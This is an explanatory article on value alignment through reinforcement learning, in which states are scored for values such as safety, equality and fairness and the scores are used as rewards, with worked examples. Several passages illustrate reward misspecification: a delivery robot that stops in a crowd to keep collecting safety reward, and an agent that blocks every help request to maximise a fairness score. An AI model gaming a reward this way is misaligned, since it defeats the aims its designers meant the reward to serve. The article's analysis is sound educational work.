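# Scoring World States for Human Values and Using the Scores as Reinforcement-Learning Rewards

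## What a learning agent maximises, and the proposal to pay it for good states

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Training strengthens behaviour only according to the reward it earns, so the agent has no incentive to respect anything its designers left out of the reward. Research on value alignment looks for ways to make artificial agents act in keeping with human values such as safety or fairness. One approach is to score each state of the world by how well it serves a value, and to give the agent that score as a reward during training, in addition to the reward for its ordinary job. This approach grew out of work on multi-agent systems and on learning with several objectives.

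### A delivery robot with three blocks to cover

A delivery robot drives along a street of three blocks, the middle one full of pedestrians. Its designers reward only speed, giving it 2 points for each block it drives fast and 1 point for each block it drives slowly. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position, its speed and the people around it. An *action* is something the robot can do next, here driving the next block fast or slowly. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, and it may involve chance, since a pedestrian can step off the kerb. The *reward* is the number that comes with each transition, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in every state.

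States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. According to the general text *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some optimal policy depends only on the current state if transitions and rewards have the Markov property and do not change over time. So designers who wanted to penalise the robot for frightening the same pedestrian twice would have to record the first fright in the state.

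What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives all three blocks fast gets a total reward of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.42. One that slows down for the pedestrians gets 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.52. A robot that learns correctly from a reward for speed alone will therefore drive fast through the crowd.

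When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the *expected return*, the average return over everything that might happen under a policy π. *HAVA* (2025), a method for combining a task with social and legal norms, writes it as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R_task(sₜ, aₜ)], where R_task is the *task reward*, given for the job the agent has to do. Because the expected return is an average, the sizes of the returns matter as well as their order. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a successful run returns 10, an idle one 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes one time in six and otherwise succeeds therefore averages 0, the same as doing nothing.

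Now suppose the designers of the delivery robot also score each block for safety: 0 if the street is empty, −0.8 if the robot drives fast among people, and 0.6 if it drives slowly among them. Such a score, usually between −1 and 1, is called an *alignment score*, and the reward designers derive from it is the *value reward*. Here they simply add the score to the task reward at every step.

| Policy | Return from speed | Return from safety | Sum |
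|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on every block | 5.42 | −0.72 | 4.70 |
| Slow only among people | 4.52 | 0.54 | 5.06 |
| Slow on every block | 2.71 | 0.54 | 3.25 |

The robot that slows down for the crowd now comes out ahead.

### Two things called "value"

The word "value" causes confusion in this field because it also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning. A *value function* gives the expected return from a given state onwards and has no ethical content. When the robot is racing through the crowd, its state has a value of 2 in this technical sense under the speed reward, because one more fast block lies ahead, but a safety score of −0.8. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses the ethical sense, in which values are, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and about what sorts of things people ought to promote.

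The two senses are easy to confuse. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes values as "predictions of rewards", but then reads "value judgments" in the same passage as judgements about worth. That reading helps Roff conclude that a reinforcement learner is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who chooses each act for the pleasure it yields. Both do maximise a sum, and Gabriel agrees that moral theories of this shape are probably the easiest to fit to reinforcement learning. But the sum can be of anything. Designers may well fill it with penalties for broken promises, in which case the agent still maximises a sum but is not a hedonist.

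*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) finds a related confusion in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The paper argues that treating what someone values as a reward signal conflates two different things in human psychology. From here on, "value" therefore means only an abstract standard, such as safety or fairness, by which people judge states and actions, and "expected return" means the technical quantity.

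### Several rewards at once

Adding speed and safety together straight away hides the fact that the designers have two aims. A *multi-objective decision process* keeps the aims separate. Each step yields a list of rewards, one for each objective, so each policy has a list of expected returns: (5.42, −0.72) for the robot that always races and (4.52, 0.54) for the one that slows down among people. These lists alone do not determine which policy is better. As Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, there is no complete ranking of policies until someone supplies a function that turns each list into a single number. Such a function is called a *scalarisation*. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each return by a weight and adds the results.

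Some policies can be ruled out before anyone chooses weights. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, gives the example of three policies with returns (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3). Both (7, 2) and (6, 3) beat (5, 0) on each objective, so there is no reason to choose (5, 0), whatever one's priorities. The other two are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Equal weights give them the same score. Slightly more weight on the first objective selects (7, 2), and slightly more on the second selects (6, 3).

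The same paper at first calls a policy Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it in all objectives, and only later gives a stricter definition, equivalent to the one above. The two definitions can differ when policies tie on an objective. The robot that drives slowly on every block is exactly as safe as the robot that slows down only among people, but it is slower. No policy beats it on both safety and speed, so it would be Pareto-optimal under the first definition. The stricter definition rules it out, even though no policy in the table is safer.

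The weighted sum is popular because it reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues warn that it may not capture the behaviour people intended, which is why many methods use other functions of the returns.

### The proposal and its weak points

Under this proposal, designers choose the values that matter for the job, write or learn a rule that scores states for each value, turn the scores into a reward, and combine that reward with the task reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) describe a compact version in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. The agent has an individual reward for its original objective and an ethical reward for how ethical its actions are, and a procedure merges the two so that the agent can learn with a standard algorithm. Modifying the reward is the usual approach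 in this literature. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted papers by the component of the learning system they modified to get ethical behaviour, and listed 22 under the reward function and eight under the policy.

Each step can fail, and the delivery robot is enough to show how.

The chosen values can leave out something people care about. A robot scored on safety but not on accessibility could stand on a wheelchair ramp for an hour without losing a point. Designers also do not always make the choice openly. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed did not state their ethical assumptions explicitly.

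The scoring rule can misdescribe the value. If "among people" means pedestrians within two metres, a cyclist three metres away does not affect the score. It is also hard to say why racing through a crowd should score −0.8 rather than −0.5. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, examined how hard it is to set such numbers by hand and proposed deriving them from mathematical models. The models gave more consistent results and outperformed hand-programmed reward functions, although the team had written those functions itself.

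Converting correct scores into rewards can still favour the wrong behaviour. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for a step it spends moving slowly among pedestrians. Suppose it gets the same reward for standing still there, and the run never ends. A robot that reaches the crowd and stops then gets a total discounted reward of 2 + 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.81 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 8.30, while one that delivers the parcel gets 5.06.

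Finally, one reward can outweigh the other when the two are combined. If the safety score is multiplied by anything below about 0.71, racing through the crowd once again brings more reward than slowing down. The division between task and values is also partly a design choice. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), an autonomous vehicle learns to respect the values of safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is the vehicle's own task.

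### Why write the scores down at all

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an agent instead learn a single reward from people's reactions. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns the user's intentions from that feedback, without the user having to define them. The agent then trains on the rewards the model produces.

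Those who prefer explicit scores want to see which values the agent is working towards. If a single learned number represents people's approval, it may be low because the robot was dangerous or because it was late, and nobody can tell which from the number. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a separate reward component for each value because a system can then recognise the values and respect them under varying conditions. Separate components also let users change the weight given to each value. Vamplew and colleagues note that if an agent has already learned a set of policies for different trade-offs, its users can switch to another policy without retraining when their priorities change. In their 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues also object that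 an agent that learns by copying human behaviour picks up human habits, which may or may not be ethical.

Leike and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that some of what users want may have no precise formal statement, and so can only be learned. This is a fair point, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues themselves admit that attempts to make values operational are prone to misspecification. But it is a stronger objection to writing scores by hand than to keeping them separate, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' own algorithm learns one reward per value from people's comparisons of behaviour. The drawback of separate scores is that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives. Most work considers two to four, whereas the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values would require ten.

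### What "value alignment" means

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found the definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that expresses abstract values and puts them into practice in varied contexts. Most definitions instead describe a goal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) reports the common one, that AI systems should act in line with human intentions or values. The paper replaces it with an account from economics, in which misalignment arises when a system has the wrong objectives or has different information from the people it acts for.

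"Intentions or values" can mean several things. Leike and colleagues mean the user's intentions. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: instructions, expressed intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. These can differ even in simple cases. A customer who tells the robot to hurry may well also intend and prefer that it hurry, but the instruction, intention and preference all leave out the safety of pedestrians. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses a shorter list (instruction, intention, preference, value) and treats value alignment as the most advanced level, where a system has to tell right from wrong.

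*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) divides the field by what researchers fear. For some, an aligned system reliably does the task its developers intended. For others, it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and for a third group, its goals would not lead it to take control from humans. Paying an agent for good states does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It shapes the measurable behaviour of one system, as work on reliability does, but it applies an ethical standard from outside the task, as work on social harm does.

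Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir give the narrow definition that fits the method: an agent behaves in a value-aligned way if its actions promote a given human value, and the score measures how much they promote it. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) applies a similar idea to norms, which align with a value to the extent that following them moves the world into more preferred states. Under the 2022 paper's stricter standard, the agent must act in the most praiseworthy way possible and never break a moral norm.

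On the narrow definition, alignment always means alignment with a particular score that somebody fixed beforehand. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment should be assessed this way, because people who reconstruct the target from the eventual consequences can make it fit almost any verdict. The drawback is that if the robot creeps through the crowd at 0.6 a step and a child trips over it, the robot was still aligned with the safety score, and the blame falls on whoever wrote the score.

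## How a value becomes a score on states

The delivery robot's designers needed a rule that takes a description of the street and returns a number for safety. The usual form of such a rule comes from two papers written at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona. Both papers are about finding good *norms*, rules that a designer imposes on a group of agents, rather than training a learning agent. Telling good norms from bad ones requires grading the situations that follow from them, and the same grades can serve as rewards.

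### Preferring one state to another

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which goes back to a 2019 workshop paper, treats a value as a graded preference between two states. The function Prf(s, s′) returns a number from −1 to 1, which is positive if s′ is better than s by that value, negative if it is worse, and 0 if the two are equally good. Each agent has its own Prf for each value, because two people can both care about equality but disagree about what serves it.

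Only some facts about a state should affect the preference. If the value is equality between men and women, equal pay and equal parental leave matter, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 does not. Sierra and colleagues write this as

Prf(s, s′) = f(P(s ⊨ Φ), P(s′ ⊨ Φ))

where Φ is the set of properties that bear on the value and P(s ⊨ Φ) is the degree to which state s has them. They leave both f and P to future work, so the definition settles the form of a value but none of its content.

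Sierra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma as their example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The players repeat the game, and a state is the pair of their totals so far, (x, y). The paper gives four formulas that the first player might use for equality, which the table shortens with two terms. The *gap* in a state is the difference between the totals divided by the larger one. A player's *rise* is the change in their total divided by the larger of its old and new values. The table applies each formula to the same event, in which both totals start at 6, the first player defects while the second cooperates, and the state becomes (15, 6).

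| What the first player wants | Formula | Prf |
|---|---|---|
| More equality | old gap − new gap | −0.60 |
| More equality, if my total does not fall | (1 − new gap) × my rise | 0.24 |
| A higher total for me, if equality does not fall | half my rise − half the other's rise | 0.30 |
| A higher total for me, whatever happens to equality | my rise | 0.60 |

The fourth formula does not measure equality, despite its name. The second and third do not match their descriptions, because both return a positive number even though equality fell. The second can never be negative in this game, since totals never go down.

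Sierra and colleagues then simulated games of ten rounds under different taxes. Under the first formula, a progressive tax (3 on winnings of 6, 5 on winnings of 9, and nothing on winnings of 0 or 3) was best for equality whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. A flat tax of one third did no better than no tax, because it multiplies both players' totals by two thirds and so doesn't change the relative gap between them. Under the second and third formulas, the choice of tax usually made no difference.

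### Scoring one state at a time

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, kept Prf but used the formula 1 − 4 × Gini(s′) for equality, which depends only on the later state. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Their game starts from perfect equality, and they thought it more helpful to track the disparity that builds up than to compare consecutive states. If two players with equal totals keep cooperating, the older formula gives 0 every round because the gap never changes, while the new one gives 1 because the players remain equal.

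Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, dropped the earlier state altogether. For each value v they define a function

f_v : S → [−1, 1]

on the set S of states. A result near −1 means that the state strongly opposes the value, 0 that it is neutral, and 1 that it strongly promotes it. This is the alignment score. Before anyone can write f_v, the value needs a concrete meaning in the domain at hand, its *grounding*. In tax policy, equality may mean redistributing wealth, and in a household, splitting the chores evenly. Montes and Sierra leave this step entirely to the designer.

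Scores have a limited range so that designers can compare values. With unlimited scores, it would be hard to tell which value a system pursues more aggressively. But even with a shared range, the definition doesn't ensure that a score of 0.5 for equality is as good as 0.5 for fairness.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) let scores be any real number and assign them to whatever the decision is about, such as routes for a car journey. In their example, a congested route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a slightly slower motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. These scores rank the routes on each value but do not show whether either route is good. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also warn that any combination of the two scores depends on the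 units of measurement.

### From scores to comparisons and back

A score on single states can always be turned into a comparison of two states by subtracting the first state's score from the second's. The difference lies between −2 and 2, so halving it gives a number in the range of Prf. If the first state scores −0.2 and the second 0.6, the preference for the second is 0.4. With comparisons made this way, if B is preferred to A and C to B, then C is always preferred to A, which the definition of Prf does not guarantee.

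Conversely, a designer can turn preferences into scores by picking a reference state, scoring it 0, and scoring every other state by the preference Prf gives for it over the reference. This reproduces the original preferences only if, for any states A, B and C, the preference for C over A equals the preference for B over A plus the preference for C over B. The first formula in the table meets this condition because it is a difference between two single-state scores.

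The second formula fails because it gives 0.24 for (15, 6) compared with (6, 6), but −0.6 for (6, 6) compared with (15, 6). Subtracting scores would give the same number with opposite signs. So no score on single states can reproduce this preference, and a designer who converts it to one anyway loses how the judgement depends on the starting point. People's judgements may well depend on the starting point, for instance if they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

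Even when the conversion works, the score's zero point is arbitrary, because comparing two societies can show that one is more equal than the other without showing whether either is equal. The step from Prf to f_v also replaces a particular person's Prf with one score for the whole system, and the designer decides what that score measures.

### A society of taxpayers

Montes and Sierra try out their definition on a simulated society of 200 agents, each of whom starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. The simulation ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. A state lists each agent's wealth and group. At each step, agents pay a share of their wealth into a common fund at a rate that depends on their group. The fund grows by 5% and goes back to the agents in shares that also depend on their group. Ten agents are *evaders*, who always try not to pay.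 The authorities catch each evader with some probability, at most one half, and then collect the tax plus a fine. To grade a set of tax rules, Montes and Sierra run the society for ten steps, score the final state, and average the scores over 500 runs.

The equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini. For n agents with wealth x₁ to xₙ and average wealth x̄, the Gini index is

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

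If four people have wealth 10, 20, 30 and 40, the six pairs differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, for a total of 100. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it is 200. The average wealth is 25, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800. The Gini index is 200/800 = 0.25, and the equality score is 0.5. If one person instead has all 100 and the other three have nothing, three pairs differ by 100, the double sum is 600, the Gini index is 0.75 and the score is −0.5.

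Four people cannot be more unequal than that, yet the score is only −0.5. The highest possible Gini index for n people is (n − 1)/n, so the lowest possible score is −0.99 in a society of 200 and 0 for a pair. That is why the two-player version multiplied the index by 4 instead of 2. Reusing an equality score in a smaller group changes its meaning. The Gini index is also only one of many formulas for income inequality; *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) lists the Palma ratio and the Theil index as others.

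Fairness in this society means that evaders should end up poor. The score is 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1, so each of the ten evaders who drops into the poorest group adds 0.2. The score can reach 1 because all ten evaders fit into a group of 40. With 80 evaders, at most half would fit, and the score could not exceed 0. Montes and Sierra note that the formula would need changing in such a case.

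With the tax system switched off, nobody's wealth changes, and the society scores 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness. Both scores are roughly what chance would produce. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about one third. If the evaders are scattered at random, about a fifth of them belong to the poorest fifth of the population, which gives 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. The fairness score is strange, however, because the society counts as seriously unfair even though nobody owes any tax and so nobody has evaded any.

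### What a state leaves out

The strange verdict comes from *consequentialism*, the view that outcomes determine what is right, which both definitions explicitly assume. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that it is by far the most common stance in work of this kind. Montes and Sierra take a wider account of values from Schwartz, in which values "refer to desirable goals, end states or behaviours", but the formal definition covers end states and not behaviours.

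Suppose a state records who has bread, and the score rises when a hungry person gets a loaf. The score is then the same whether she bought the loaf or stole it. If the state also lists everyone's money, we can tell theft from purchase, because a theft leaves the baker with one less loaf and no more money. But so would a gift, so we still couldn't tell theft from giving. Likewise, in the tax society, burglars who redistributed the wealth would raise the equality score just as much as the tax office.

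### Scoring the whole step

The wrong in stealing the loaf lies in a single act, so scoring that act along with the states is enough to capture it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define alignment on the transition (s, a, s′), which consists of the state before, the action and the state after. The score again lies between −1 and 1. Going from hungry to fed might now score −0.8 if the person steals the food and 0.6 if they accept it as a gift. Both earlier definitions are special cases of this one, since Prf ignores the action and f_v ignores both the action and the earlier state.

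This form suits reinforcement learning, where rewards can depend on all three parts of a transition. It also matches how people describe some real decisions. Osman reports on work with a Barcelona hospital in which each case consists of a patient's state, an action, and the change in the patient's state afterwards. Doctors mark which of four bioethical values the case promotes or demotes.

Scoring the transition also penalizes a theft only once. A designer could instead record the theft permanently in the state and lower the score of every state that carries the record. If the agent receives the state's score at each step, it is then penalized at every step after the theft. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of −0.8 at every step forever adds up to −8. That may be right for a lasting loss of trust, but it is a different judgement from penalizing the act once.

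### Remembering earlier steps

Sometimes even the whole transition contains too little information. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. In the other, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, so a score on the final state cannot distinguish them. Under the first plan, however, B is 20,000 doses behind after one month and 40,000 behind after two. Scoring the state every month reveals this difference if the state contains running totals.

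Their second example removes the running totals from the state. Someone hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, who eat them immediately. Whether it is fair to give the next doughnut to the first child depends on who got the earlier ones, which neither the current state nor the current action records. Rewards for single steps can't solve this, because if giving a doughnut to the same child always earns the same reward, then giving all 24 to the child with the highest reward earns at least as much as giving eight to each.

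The same difficulty affects the definition of alignment in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' paper on the value systems of societies. They define alignment as an ordering of whole *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions an agent goes through. Such an ordering can take any amount of history into account, but they consider only orderings that a reward on single state-action pairs can express. These orderings can't capture equal shares of doughnuts unless the state includes a tally.

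The remedy is to add the tally to the state, just as the delivery robot's designers would have to record whom it had already frightened. *HAVA* does something similar with an agent's reputation, which it recalculates from the agent's conduct at each step and includes in the next state. Some groundings require such a record from the start. *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (2023), which arranges values in taxonomies from abstract to checkable, gives the example of a mutual aid group where fairness means not asking for more help than one has volunteered, so the system has to count both requests and offers.

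Alamdari and colleagues prove when a finite memory is enough. The measure of how well each person has done so far must have only finitely many possible values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to work out the current value by reading the history one step at a time. "Did the first child get the last doughnut?" meets this condition, but a count that can grow forever does not. In practice, runs end, so counts stay finite, but they can still slow learning. In one of their simulations, a shop has five customers and one fresh doughnut at each of 100 steps, which allows more than 96 million different tallies.

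The FairQCM algorithm learns more from each real step by also calculating the reward that step would have earned under other tallies and learning from those imagined cases. In the doughnut shop and in a simulation of bank lending, it achieved higher fairness scores than learners that had the same memory but learned only from real experience.

### Grading actions and norms directly

Serramia and colleagues relate norms and actions directly to values, without going through states. In their earlier work, a predefined function lists which values each norm supports, and an algorithm looks for the set of norms with the most support. Montes and Sierra call this view deontological, meaning it judges conduct by rules and duties rather than by results. The label fits loosely at best, since a method that picks the highest total still trades one consideration against another.

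Montes and Sierra object that such a list comes without justification, and that only the outcomes can show how far a norm supports a value. The prisoner's dilemma simulation supports their objection. In it, the flat tax did not promote equality, although someone filling in the list by hand could easily have assumed that it would.

Direct grading, however, can separate praise for doing something from blame for not doing it. Serramia and colleagues later gave each action two marks for each value, one for doing it and one for leaving it undone, so picking up a stranger's litter can be praiseworthy even if leaving it there is not blameworthy. A state score cannot express this distinction, because a littered street scores the same whether or not anyone had a duty to clean it.

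## Which values to score, and what each one means

When the designers of the delivery robot gave it a safety score, they decided to put safety on the list of values and to define it as driving slowly among people. Designers often make these two decisions at once, but they can get each one wrong in a different way. The robot could block a wheelchair ramp without losing any reward because it had no score for accessibility. If the designers add one that only means "keep ramps clear", the robot can still glide up silently behind a blind pedestrian. Accessibility would already be on the list by then, so they would need to change its formula.

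### Ready-made lists

Designers can take a list of values from psychology. Schwartz's ten basic values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They describe what motivates people, which is not always what a machine should promote. Power, for example, covers status and dominance over others, and few people would want a robot rewarded for promoting those. Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, groups moral intuitions under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. This list is closer to morality, but it also describes how people judge rather than how they should, and it has no separate category for privacy.

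The four principles of medical ethics, which were designed as guidance, are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's decisions) and justice (sharing benefits, risks and costs fairly). Hospital del Mar in Barcelona had already adopted all four, but in discussions described in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), its doctors also raised cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life as values.

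### Asking the people affected

In value sensitive design, technology designers find out what matters to the people who will use a system or live with its effects. The approach defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, so it has no fixed list of values. Osman and d'Inverno also favor an open list, because values differ between places and change with technology. They found that firefighters in Costa Rica held quite different values from firefighters in Catalonia.

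But interviews leave out those who don't take part, including animals and people not yet born. They can also miss things that the interviewees have stopped hoping for. Gabriel notes that people who have had few opportunities often come to want less than they deserve. His point is about preferences, but it applies just as well to interviews. A fixed list helps because it prompts designers to ask about values that nobody has mentioned. The hospital ended up using four values from the profession and three from its own doctors.

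The values in a mixed list tend to overlap, so the same fact can count twice. Suppose a treatment relieves a patient's pain but goes against the patient's wishes, and scores 0.6 for beneficence and −0.8 for autonomy, which sum to −0.2. If the designers add pain control as a separate value, the treatment scores 0.6 for that as well, and the sum becomes 0.4. An agent that learns from this sum will override the patient, although nobody decided that pain should matter twice as much.

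### Value taxonomies

Osman and d'Inverno organise values in a *taxonomy*, a diagram that runs from general concepts at the top to measurable properties at the bottom. Fairness might sit at the top, with "reciprocity" and "fair treatment" below it. "Balanced give and take" sits below reciprocity and above a property that a computer can check, such as whether a member has asked for more help than they have given. These properties are the value's grounding, and nothing can sit below them. A concept can sit below two others, as "equal treatment" does below social justice and equality.

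Each concept and property also has an *importance*, which Osman and d'Inverno represent as a number from −1 (opposed) to 1 (most important). A concept's importance must equal the average of the importances directly below it. If fairness has importance 0.6 and one of its two branches has 0.8, the other must have 0.4. An algorithm fills in missing numbers this way and reports an error if the given ones contradict each other.

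To score a situation, Osman and d'Inverno multiply how well it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then average over the n properties:

alignment = (1/n) × Σ importance(p) × satisfaction(p)

A property that sits under two concepts appears only once in this sum, which removes one source of double counting. Osman and d'Inverno also suggest an optional factor, the number of paths from the top of the diagram to the property, but this would bring the double counting back. The diagram also doesn't prevent double counting when two differently worded properties measure nearly the same thing.

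### Two meanings of fairness in one group

Osman and d'Inverno used the example of uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single parents took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they did not want members who always asked for help and never offered it. A community that supports older people rejected this meaning, because its older members were meant to be free to ask for help without giving any back. Its definition of fairness was dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

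Here is one month in a small group of the second kind.

| Member | Requests made | Tasks done for others |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 |
| Carmen | 4 | 0 |
| David | 3 | 0 |
| Elena | 3 | 0 |

Suppose fairness means "take no more than you give". A simple score is twice the share of members who meet this standard, minus 1. Only Ana and Ben meet it, so the score is 2 × 2/5 − 1 = −0.2.

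Now suppose fairness means "equal workload". Let Δ be the share of tasks that would have to change hands for all volunteers to have done the same number. If Ben had done one of Ana's tasks, they would have done five each, so Δ is 1/10. Osman and d'Inverno have the designer choose a threshold ε, below which the division counts as balanced. The score is then

1 − Δ/ε if Δ < ε, and −(Δ − ε)/(Δ_max − ε) otherwise,

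where Δ_max is the largest value Δ can take. With ε = 0.25, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6.

So the same month is slightly unfair under one meaning and clearly fair under the other, and the two scores would train an agent to do different things. An agent rewarded for equal workload would pass one of Ana's tasks to Ben. An agent rewarded for "take no more than you give" could block every request from Carmen, David and Elena. Members who ask for nothing take no more than they give, so the score would rise to 1 and nobody would get any help.

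Small details of the formula also matter. If "equal workload" covers all five members instead of just the two volunteers, an equal share is two tasks each. Six of the ten tasks would then have to be reassigned, out of a possible maximum of eight, and the score drops from 0.6 to −0.64.

Importance then determines how much each meaning counts. In the example, the single parents later decide that both properties matter and give them importances of 0.8 and 0.7, so the month above scores (0.8 × −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6)/2 = 0.13. The community that supports older people gives the properties importances of 0 and 0.9, so the same month scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This assumes that the property with zero importance drops out of the average, as in Osman and d'Inverno's own calculation. If it stayed in, the score would be 0.27.

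Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Osman and d'Inverno define balanced give and take as a ratio of requests to offers *greater* than 1, and their score rises as members ask for more relative to what they offer. An agent trained on this formula would be rewarded for encouraging greed, which is the opposite of what the single parents wanted. The formula also contradicts an example earlier in the same paper. The shorter version, *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), contains the same error.

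### Borrowing a formula from experts

Designers can borrow a formula from a field that already measures what matters, instead of inventing one or inferring it from people's comparisons of situations. Rigley and colleagues recommend this as the alternative to setting numbers by hand. In their view, because ecologists consult population models when deciding whether to cull an invasive species, a machine that makes such decisions should learn from the same models. They describe this as "cutting out the error-prone middle human", although they agree that people must still supply the moral principles.

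The experiments tested the idea on three simulated drone tasks, each on five maps of 20 by 20 squares. On each map, they compared one model-based reward with five that a programmer had written and tuned by hand.

| Drone's task | Model behind the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop aid in a disaster area | Formulas that predict deaths, people affected and damage costs | Relieved more total damage than the hand-written average on four of five maps, but some hand-written rewards did better |
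| Cross a game reserve | Equations for predator and prey populations | Never disturbed the wildlife, while the hand-written rewards led to significantly more disturbance |
| Take a defibrillator to a cardiac arrest patient | Survival curve from emergency medicine | Beat the hand-written average and equalled the best |

A model such as the survival curve can account for early delays doing more harm than later ones, which a fixed penalty per minute cannot. The curve puts the patient's chance of survival at 0.549 × t^(−0.584), where t is the time to defibrillation in minutes. The chance falls from 55% at one minute to 37% at two, but by only about one percentage point between the ninth and tenth minutes. The best hand-written reward subtracted one point per step and still did just as well, because the shortest route is best under either rule.

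Rigley and colleagues judged the drones largely by the same models that had supplied the rewards, so these results are less impressive than they look. The experiments show that a model is a fairly dependable way to pursue a meaning that someone has already chosen for a value, but not that the meaning is right. In the defibrillator task, beneficence and non-maleficence are both scored as the chance of survival, and autonomy and justice aren't scored. A patient's refusal of resuscitation therefore wouldn't change the score. In the disaster task, predicted damage costs rise with an area's GDP, so this part of the score rewards sending aid to richer places.

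### Fair principles instead of true ones

People may agree on a value's name and still disagree about its meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness, but substantial disagreement about how to interpret them. Some people think fairness only requires a process free of bias, while others also ask who gains and who loses. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) say that communities also interpret justice and dignity differently, and they want benchmarks for ethical learning agents to state which interpretation they use.

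Gabriel argues against trying to settle such disputes by finding the true moral theory and programming it in. The leading theories, at least in Western philosophy, either have implications that seem plainly wrong in some cases or leave too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building one theory into powerful machines would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair while keeping their own beliefs.

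People can accept the same principle for different reasons. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for alignment, but rights against violence, which have wide support, give little guidance on what a machine should aim for. Rights to food or healthcare give more guidance but have less support.

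Another approach comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the customer, the pedestrian or the robot's owner would be unlikely to choose a reward for speed alone. Gabriel's remaining option is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

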